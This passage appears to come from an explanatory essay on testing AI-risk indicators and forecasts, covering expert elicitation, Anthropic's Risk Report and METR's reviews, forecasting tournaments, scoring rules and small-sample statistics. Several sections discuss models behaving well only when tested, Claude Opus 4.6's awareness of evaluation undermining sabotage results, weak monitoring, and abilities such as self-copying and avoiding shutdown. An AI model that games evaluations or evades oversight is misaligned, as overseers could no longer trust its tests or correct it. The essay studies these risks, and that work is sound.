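SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, fills this gap with expert judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its method, which they developed for cyberattacks. It has six steps:

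1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose a benchmark relevant to each input and rank its tasks by difficulty.
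5. Ask experts how each input would change if AI could solve the tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the yearly harm.

The fifth step connects the indicator to the risk. For example, experts might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a particular task were the hardest that its AI model could solve more than nine times in ten. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They then discuss their answers and revise them. Interpolating between these points gives a curve that shows the input for a model with a given score.

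In the last step, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input and calculates the resulting harm. Each round uses one expert's answers for every input, so that a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with other experts'.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in expected damage. Suppose that 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and a success costs $5 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 30 groups, 15 attempts, 8% and $6 million, the expected damage rises to $216 million, more than four times as much, although no input has doubled.

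This is an advance on reporting a benchmark score and leaving readers to guess what it means. But the curve can only be as good as the experts' answers, and it can't distinguish between models that solve the hardest task. SaferAI's cyber models relied mainly on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Now that Claude Mythos Preview has saturated Cybench, a curve based on that benchmark would give the same estimate for any stronger model. The work is also slow. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

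They therefore also tried using an AI model to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. When they gave it two benchmarks that test similar abilities, its estimates of AI's effect differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the simulated experts were consistent, but it doesn't show whether their estimates were accurate.

### Checking one link at a time

Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues proposed several ways to check parts of a risk model without waiting for a catastrophe. The most direct is a randomised trial of a single link in the model.

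In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. They attempted laboratory tasks that together imitated part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On one task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but that difference could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

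The trial tested the step from the information an AI model can give to what a novice can do with it. The result conflicts with a risk model in which AI triples novices' success, but it is consistent with a 50% increase or no effect. So few people completed the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on completion. The AI models it tested were from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

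*Sensitivity analysis* shows which links most need a trial. The analyst changes one input at a time and sees how much the result changes. In the fault tree above, doubling the chance of tricking an employee raises the attack's chance of success from 5.5% to only 8.5%, because the attacker already had another way in. Doubling the chance of lasting damage raises it to 11%, so an error in that input would distort the estimate more. If the conclusion changes completely within an input's plausible range, the model can't support a confident warning until someone narrows that range.

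Analysts can also check whether the ranking of factors is stable. They can rank the factors using *Shapley values*, which divide a result among its inputs by averaging what each one adds over every possible order of including them. If different experts' estimates produce the same ranking, the model is at least coherent, though the ranking could still be wrong because the experts may share a mistake. A ranking can be useful even when the total is uncertain, as it was in the Reactor Safety Study.

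The remaining proposal is to record every assumption, along with its evidence and the modellers' confidence in it. A risk model might assume, for example, that attackers can use the strongest AI models only through companies that monitor them. That assumption would fail if someone released a comparable model for anyone to download, and the record would show which estimates to revise. Workshop participants generally agreed that modellers should update their models when events like this happen, instead of waiting for a fixed date.

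### An argument examined by outsiders

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an unusually explicit argument from mechanism. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, and supports this with eight numbered claims. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist.

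A catastrophe of this kind requires all three of a capable model, misalignment in that model, and safeguards that fail. The argument can therefore hold even if one of these claims is weak, as long as another is strong. Another claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. Many risk arguments rely on this assumption without stating it.

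In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

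The conclusion therefore rested largely on a necessary condition not being met. This is a legitimate way to argue, but it works only until a more capable model meets that condition, after which the argument has to rely on its weaker steps. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this limitation.

Some of the links may also fail together. Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed misalignment partly with experience of earlier models and partly with tests of the current ones. If training teaches models to look well behaved in tests, both kinds of evidence become weaker. In March, METR (2026) had similarly warned that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested could undermine the alignment results in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model.

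Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change any conclusions during that process. Examples found only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

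METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, for its next review, which covered the risk from AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. But if outsiders with good access can't say whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is too vague to test. In February, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had been more critical of Anthropic's argument on the same subject, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

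Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims are better structured than most, but they express likelihoods in words instead of probabilities, and readers can interpret those words differently. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 2%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards fail 30% of the time. The chance of misalignment that gets past the safeguards would then be 0.6%. Another reader might choose 10% and 45%, which gives 4.5%, more than seven times as much.

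### Objections and replies

The analyst may have missed a pathway. In the fault tree, a third way into the network with a 30% chance of success would raise the attack's overall chance from 5.5% to 7.6%. Modellers can allow for unknown routes by adding a "leak" term to a gate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity, and they expect novel scenarios to be a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Jackson and colleagues address the problem by treating many current estimates as lower bounds. This works when the aim is to raise concern, because one complete pathway is enough to justify it, but an analyst who wants to reassure readers still has to cover every important pathway.

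A mechanism can also be plausible and false. Doctors had a sensible reason to suppress extra heartbeats in the patients who later took part in CAST, but the drugs killed people. Detail makes this problem worse, because people often judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler one it contains, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found, even though adding details can't make a story more probable. Testing each link separately is a partial defence, since a false mechanism should fail somewhere. Jackson and colleagues also favour building several models on different assumptions. Disagreement between the models shows which assumptions matter most, while agreement justifies more confidence only to the extent that the modellers did not all start from the same story.

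The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has checked the experts' numbers. In one test, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a careful reviewer can catch bad estimates, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that the unaltered estimates were right. Simulated experts don't solve the problem either. They agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts, and Jackson and colleagues warn that it is circular to have AI models estimate the risks of AI models.

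Experts can at least show how well they do on related questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which organisers mix in questions whose answers they already know and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. For AI, organisers could ask experts to estimate the results of trials that researchers have finished but not yet published.

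## Recording predictions before the results are known

An expert who estimates the result of an unpublished trial can't already know the answer. Forecasters can protect their own predictions in the same way through *pre-registration*, which means publishing a prediction and its scoring rule before the data exist. They should register every prediction they intend to score. Otherwise someone could make ten predictions and report only the two that succeeded.

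### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they actually believe. Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster thinks an attack has a 30% chance, and the penalty is the plain difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Saying 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, but saying 0% gives 0.30, so the rule rewards the forecaster for hiding the risk. The Brier score avoids this by squaring the difference. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

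*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The same forecaster now expects 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%.

For example, in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

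| Forecast | Brier score, given the gold medal | Brier score if AI had fallen short |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |

Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% to every question. But one question isn't enough to show that either group is poorly calibrated, because events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in 12.

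The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a catastrophe happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.980. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also proper, and it separates the two forecasts more clearly, at 6.9 and 4.6. No scoring rule helps much with forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

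### What a forward test costs

A backtest depends on researchers keeping knowledge of later events out of the method, and hindsight can still affect which benchmarks and thresholds they choose. In a forward test, the outcome doesn't exist yet, so it can't leak into an AI model's training data or the forecaster's memory. The forecaster also can't know which benchmarks will turn out to be interesting.

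Recorded predictions can take years to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's olympiad question came from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 only 38 of these had known outcomes, and the next large batch comes due in 2030.

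On those 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Their average scores don't show that both groups overestimated how fast climate technology would improve and underestimated progress in AI. Experts, for example, forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across the olympiad and three language-model benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters only 9.7%.

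Individual participants easily beat educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A warning indicator tested on such questions could look accurate by never issuing a warning.

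### Whether a good short-run record supports a long-run warning

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose views about catastrophe deserved more trust, which the tournament's organisers had hoped to learn from it.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If the more and less worried participants predict much the same for 2025, the outcomes that year can't show which group is right about 2100. The two groups still disagreed after four months of discussion.

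The experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters and less surprised by its progress, but this is only weak evidence that their worry was justified. The four AI outcomes were not independent, since rapid progress in language models probably drove all of them. They also measured what AI could do, and the two groups might agree about that and still disagree about whether it will kill people.

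Given the zero correlation, a forecaster can't currently validate a warning about 2100 by pointing to good predictions about 2025. The result doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant, since it covers only 38 questions and only some of them were about AI. For near-term predictions to validate such a warning, they would have to address questions on which the long-run disagreement depends.

### Looking for questions that matter

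The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them spend eight weeks reading, arguing and proposing questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. At the end, the median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics.

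One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Judging by the participants' forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which supply most of the indicators people watch, did not look strong.

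The gap is hard to close for a mathematical reason. People can't consistently expect their own forecast to rise, because they would then raise it now. So if both camps give "yes" the same probability, and neither answer would reverse which camp has the higher forecast, the average gap after the answer is the same as the gap before it. If one answer narrows the gap, the other must widen it. A question can narrow the gap on average only if the camps also disagree about what the answer will be.

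A question can still be informative to each person separately. One way to measure its value is to ask how much uncertainty the answer would remove. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 for a 50% chance and 0 for a certainty. If *c* is the chance of a "yes", the value of the question is

*H*(risk now) − [*c* × *H*(risk after yes) + (1 − *c*) × *H*(risk after no)].

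Dividing this by *H*(risk now) compares the question with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that at least half of each group had a question worth at least 5–10% of the oracle, and gives two examples of what such a question would look like. The last row applies the formula to them:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
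| Risk now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a "yes" | 20% | 20% |
| Risk after "yes" | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk after "no" | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 5% | 9% |

A *conditional tree* strings such questions together. The organisers put the most informative question at the top, and for each answer they look for the question that would be most informative next. The institute has a project that uses AI experts' forecasts to build one for AI risk. For the hacking claim, a small tree with invented numbers might look like this:

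| Does a model cross the threshold? | Can anyone then download a comparable model? | Chance of this path | Chance of a $1 billion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 45% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 15% |
| No | Not asked | 60% | 5% |

Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the results gives a 15% chance of an attack overall. The top question removes 14% of the uncertainty. If everyone were 95% sure that a model would cross the threshold, and the risks after each answer stayed the same, the question would remove less than 2%, because people would learn almost nothing from a "yes".

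This measure is useful for choosing what to monitor, but it is seriously limited because it shows only how much people expect to change their minds, and those changes may be mistaken. In the disagreement study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their views on AI risk, which would be a strange warning indicator.

### METR's seven-month doubling

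Some forecasts about AI progress have already had time to succeed or fail. In March 2025 Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon, and their data showed it doubling about every seven months since 2019. They were describing a trend, not registering a forecast, but many people extended it. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that first study, it implies the growth in the third column below. The last two columns use METR's original and revised task suites, with METR's later estimate for Opus 4.6 added:

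| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Growth implied by the trend | Growth on original tasks | Growth on revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.7 | 1.2× | 1.7× | 2.0× |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.7× | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.4× | 5.2× | 5.3× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1× | Not measured | 12× |

The trend was too slow every time. For Opus 4.6 it implied a horizon of about three hours, below even the 5.3-hour lower bound of METR's very wide interval. The size of the miss depends on which tasks are used. GPT-5's horizon exceeded the trend by less than 50% on the tasks METR was using when the model came out, but by a factor of two on the revised tasks.

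A better forecast was available at the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis, notes that the original study had suggested the doubling time since 2024 might have been three to five months, based on only six data points. A four-month doubling time would have implied 4.8-fold growth by Opus 4.5, very close to the result. METR's revised estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days.

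*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to scale up reinforcement learning. The pace hadn't visibly slowed by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues described the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. A related forecast has already proved too low. Researchers had estimated that AI models answering without writing out any reasoning would pass a seven-minute time horizon by 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's model at probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026.

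### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project has graded the scenario repeatedly, estimating a pace for each measurable prediction, with 100% meaning that events are on schedule. For example, the leading company's valuation in the scenario reached $500 billion about two months after publication, but OpenAI took about six months, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

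In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace its scenario predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, while coding scores and AI's contribution to research were behind. The overall figure depended heavily on how the predictions were combined. Averaging individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%, but the project averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and it didn't want those to dominate. The time-horizon grade was either 104% or 66%, depending on whether the project used the trajectory from its forecasting model or the one it had published by mistake. The project also graded the scenario's descriptive passages and found most of them on pace, though it admitted that some had already been true at publication.

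By August the grade had risen to 70–90%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of that rise may have come from dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had predicted much faster progress than occurred. The project also reported clear misses, including that China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort and that a survey measure of public interest in AI had not moved.

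In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. In August, their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large effect by November below 4%.

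Outsiders can't easily check this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the testers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters who wrote the scenario deserve credit for grading themselves in public, which few others do. But they chose the categories, weights and exclusions after publication, so the grades can't support fine distinctions. The grades are good evidence that the scenario was roughly right about speed in its first year and a half, but much weaker evidence that it is right about what happens next.

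### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 was released three weeks later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast now seemed much too conservative and that she expected over 100 hours by December.

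A result above 40 hours would not by itself prove the original forecast overconfident, because Cotra had given that outcome a one-in-five chance. There may never be a clear result, because METR's old suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours and Cotra doubted that her colleagues could build suitable new tasks in time.

Cotra had also made forecasts about ten specific AI achievements, giving five an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five a 20% chance. In August she scored them, with help from two AI models, in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had clearly achieved two of the likelier five, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, and had probably achieved a third. It had not clearly achieved any of the less likely five. For example, it could not organise a wedding, but it had proved new mathematical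 results that Cotra thought met another of these forecasts in spirit. She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

That may be right, but scoring forecasts early tends to make them look too slow. An event counts as soon as it happens, but a forecast that it won't happen this year can't be confirmed until the end of December. If Cotra's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, four of the five more likely events and one of the five harder ones would happen by the end of the year. About three and one had happened by mid-August, so the probabilities could still turn out to be almost exactly right.

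### Whether one-sided errors can be corrected

Most of these errors were underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, with AI researchers somewhat closer. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

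METR's data allow a small test of whether every forecast should be sped up by the size of the past error. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon on the revised tasks doubled about every 3.7 months. Extending that trend to Opus 4.6 gives a little over 8 hours, compared with just under 7 for the seven-month trend. The measured horizon was 12 hours, which is closer to the faster forecast. But METR's wide interval included both forecasts, so the result is very weak evidence for the faster one.

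Correcting a forecast to match early results can also make it less accurate. In February the AI Futures Project adjusted its scenario's schedule to the measured pace, which moved the last stage, between automated coding and superintelligence, from 2027 to sometime between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff moved it later still. By November Lifland and colleagues expected AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The measured pace described 2025 fairly, but it was a poor guide to later progress because AI development may speed itself up.

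Correction works best when forecasters know why they were wrong. Todd identified two causes of error in forecasts made in early 2025. One was splitting the difference between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The other was misreading S-shaped curves, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd reports being more accurate after fixing both, although a later forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

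Cotra declined to mechanically raise her probabilities for full automation of AI research, because she had picked milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Most forecasting records have the same problem, because only questions with clear answers can be scored. Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and coding, but they have been about right in expecting little effect on employment and GDP so far. A single correction for "AI progress" would therefore make some of their better forecasts less accurate.

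A forecaster who wants to correct a bias can register both the original and corrected forecasts and score them on the next results. For the hacking claim, this could improve the estimate of when a model will cross the alert threshold. It would not improve the 30% estimate for a $1 billion attack afterwards, because forecasters' errors about test scores don't show whether they overestimate or underestimate what criminals will do.

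## Calculating what a few tests can show

Registered predictions and controlled experiments both produce counts, such as no false alarms in ten runs. These counts are usually small, and anyone acting on them needs to know how much they prove.

### Perfect records from small samples

Suppose an indicator has a true false-alarm rate of 26%. Each negative case then has a 74% chance of passing without an alarm, and ten in a row will do so about 5% of the time. Any lower rate would produce a clean record more often, so ten clean cases can't rule it out at the usual 95% confidence level. After *n* clean cases, the highest false-alarm rate still compatible with the record is

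1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After *n* hits in a row, the lowest compatible hit rate is 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Cases, all correct | Highest compatible false-alarm rate | Lowest compatible hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 33 | 9% | 91% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

Howe's combined alarm rule gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs of the trap language, but its actual false-alarm rate there could still be as high as 26%. Howe counts 33 blocked language-model runs in which a correctly built rule gave no false alarms, which lowers the upper limit to 9%. In the blind test at a new learning rate, all five events fell inside the predicted range, but a method that succeeds only 55% of the time would get all five right in about one such test in 20.

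For more than 30 clean cases, 3/*n* approximates the limit well. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this formula to medical researchers who have seen no cases of a suspected side effect. With only ten cases, a single false alarm raises the limit from 26% to 39%.

The 95% describes the method, which gives a limit above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. It isn't the probability that the true rate lies below the limit, as Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*. The 95% guarantee holds only if the testers fixed the number of cases beforehand. If they stop whenever the record looks good, they need a different calculation.

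Detecting rare failures takes far larger samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a set of 520 harmful prompts that researchers often use to test AI models. If a model refuses them all, its rate of harmful answers could still be 0.57%. A model that answers harmfully one time in 1,000 has a 59% chance of refusing all 520.

### Why related cases count for less

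The limits in the table apply to independent cases. Thirty clean cases of this kind put the limit at about 10%. If the thirty cases instead come from three groups of ten, and the cases in each group always turn out the same way, they are only as informative as three independent cases, and the limit rises to 63%.

Most groups fall somewhere in between. Statisticians measure the similarity within groups by the *intra-class correlation*, *ρ*, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. For groups of *m* cases, the effective sample size is roughly

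*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models mention, used 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was only 0.258, but the full set gave only about as much information as 407 independent answers. The effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile.

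Kaur warns that testers who adapt as they go can easily overcount their trials. An expert who tries a hundred attacks on a model, basing each on the last, has run one trial. To get a second, someone has to start again without knowing what happened in the first.

Repeating one test also doesn't show how an alarm performs in other settings. Another hundred blocked runs of Howe's first language would have produced a tight limit for the previous-token alarm but would not have revealed its failure in the trap language. Testers who can run only 30 negative cases will therefore usually learn more from three runs in each of ten settings than from 30 runs in one.

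### From a warning to a probability

Suppose an indicator really has the flood gauge's 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate, and the event had a 2% chance before anyone looked at the indicator. In 1,000 such situations, the indicator would give 18 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, so the event would follow about 16% of the warnings.

Bayes' rule is simpler to use with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio.

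The likelihood ratio of a warning is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 9. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, so the warning raises the odds to 9 to 49. For silence, the ratio is the chance of missing an event divided by the chance of correctly staying quiet, here 10%/90%, or 1/9. The answer depends heavily on the starting probability, or *prior*:

| Prior | After a warning | After no warning |
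|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |

We can't estimate the prior for an event that has never happened from a record of past cases, and well-informed people can disagree enormously about it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about one in 100. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 9 would have raised the managers' figure to about one in 11,000 and the engineers' to about one in 12. Both groups would have updated correctly and still disagreed about whether to launch.

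A tester should therefore report the likelihood ratio, which comes from the tests, and let readers apply their own priors. Showing the results for several priors also helps. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which assesses evidence on whether AI systems are conscious, does this without endorsing any of the priors.

The ratio is itself uncertain, partly because it depends on the alert threshold. When Boettiger and Hastings compared model fit on their simulated population, the ratio was 12 at a 5% false-alarm rate but only 1.6 at the threshold that caught 90% of collapses.

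Small samples also limit what tests can show. If an indicator scores ten hits in ten tests and no false alarms in another ten, its hit rate could still be as low as 74% and its false-alarm rate as high as 26%. The ratio of the two rates could therefore be only 2.9, although the raw results give an infinite ratio. A warning would then raise a 2% prior to less than 6%.

People can also disagree about the ratio itself, as *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) points out for evidence in court. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe to come from criminals using public models will estimate a higher hit rate for a hacking test than someone who expects it to come from an accident inside a company.

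### Checking every month

Indicators usually run continuously, which gives them more chances to be wrong. If the false-alarm rate is 10% a month and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.9¹² = 72%.

If an indicator has a 72% chance of raising at least one alarm in a year without an event, "at least one alarm this year" is weak evidence of an event. Even if the indicator never missed an event, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.72, or about 1.4, which would raise a 2% prior to 2.8%.

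If a false alarm in January guaranteed one every month, the yearly rate would be just 10%. Real indicators are probably somewhere in between, because a test that misjudges a model in one month is likely to misjudge it in the next. Mandap and colleagues note that, whatever the dependence, the yearly rate can't exceed the sum of the monthly rates. A monitor who wants to keep the yearly rate to 10% can therefore set each month's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.83%. This keeps the yearly rate within the limit, but the stricter threshold misses more events. It would also take about 360 independent clean cases to show that the monthly rate was that low.

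The alternative is to test whole years. The monitor takes the indicator's highest value in each of several past years without the event, and raises an alarm only if the current value exceeds all of them. Mandap and colleagues prove a result for screening documents. Applied to years, it would limit the yearly false-alarm rate to 10% with nine past years, or to 1% with 99. The proof requires the current year to be comparable to the earlier ones, which it isn't for an indicator of AI capability, because the scores rise every year.

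### Discounting for the move to the real event

So far the calculations treat the tested rates as if they applied to the target event, but the tests used stand-in outcomes and might be irrelevant to it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied a similar problem in scientific reports on catastrophic risks. A report's estimate assumes that its argument is sound, so readers have to allow for the chance that it isn't:

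*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(catastrophe | sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(catastrophe | flawed) × *P*(flawed).

Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and in that case the risk would be one in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

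An indicator's hit rate and false-alarm rate can go through the same mixture. Let *w* be the chance that the test results carry over to the real event. If they don't, assume the indicator gives a warning with probability *u* whether or not the event is coming. The discounted likelihood ratio is

(*w* × hit rate + (1 − *w*) × *u*) / (*w* × false-alarm rate + (1 − *w*) × *u*).

If *u* equals the tested false-alarm rate, this simplifies to *w* × tested ratio + (1 − *w*). A tested ratio of 9 with an even chance of carrying over becomes 4.5 + 0.5, or 5. With a 2% prior, the results are:

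| Chance that the tests carry over | Ratio if *u* is 10% | Probability after a warning | Ratio if *u* is 50% | Probability after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 16% | 9 | 16% |
| 50% | 5 | 9.3% | 2.3 | 4.5% |
| 25% | 3 | 5.8% | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.5% | 1.2 | 2.3% |

The columns for 50% matter because an indicator that stops working may become noisier, as Howe's previous-token alarm did in the trap language. The simplified formula would then give too favorable a result.

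The mixture also limits what more testing in the same setting can achieve. If *w* is 50% and *u* is 10%, even an indicator that was perfect in every test would have a discounted ratio of only 11. Beyond a certain point, the tester has to raise *w* by trying the indicator on different kinds of event or finding better evidence for the mechanism.

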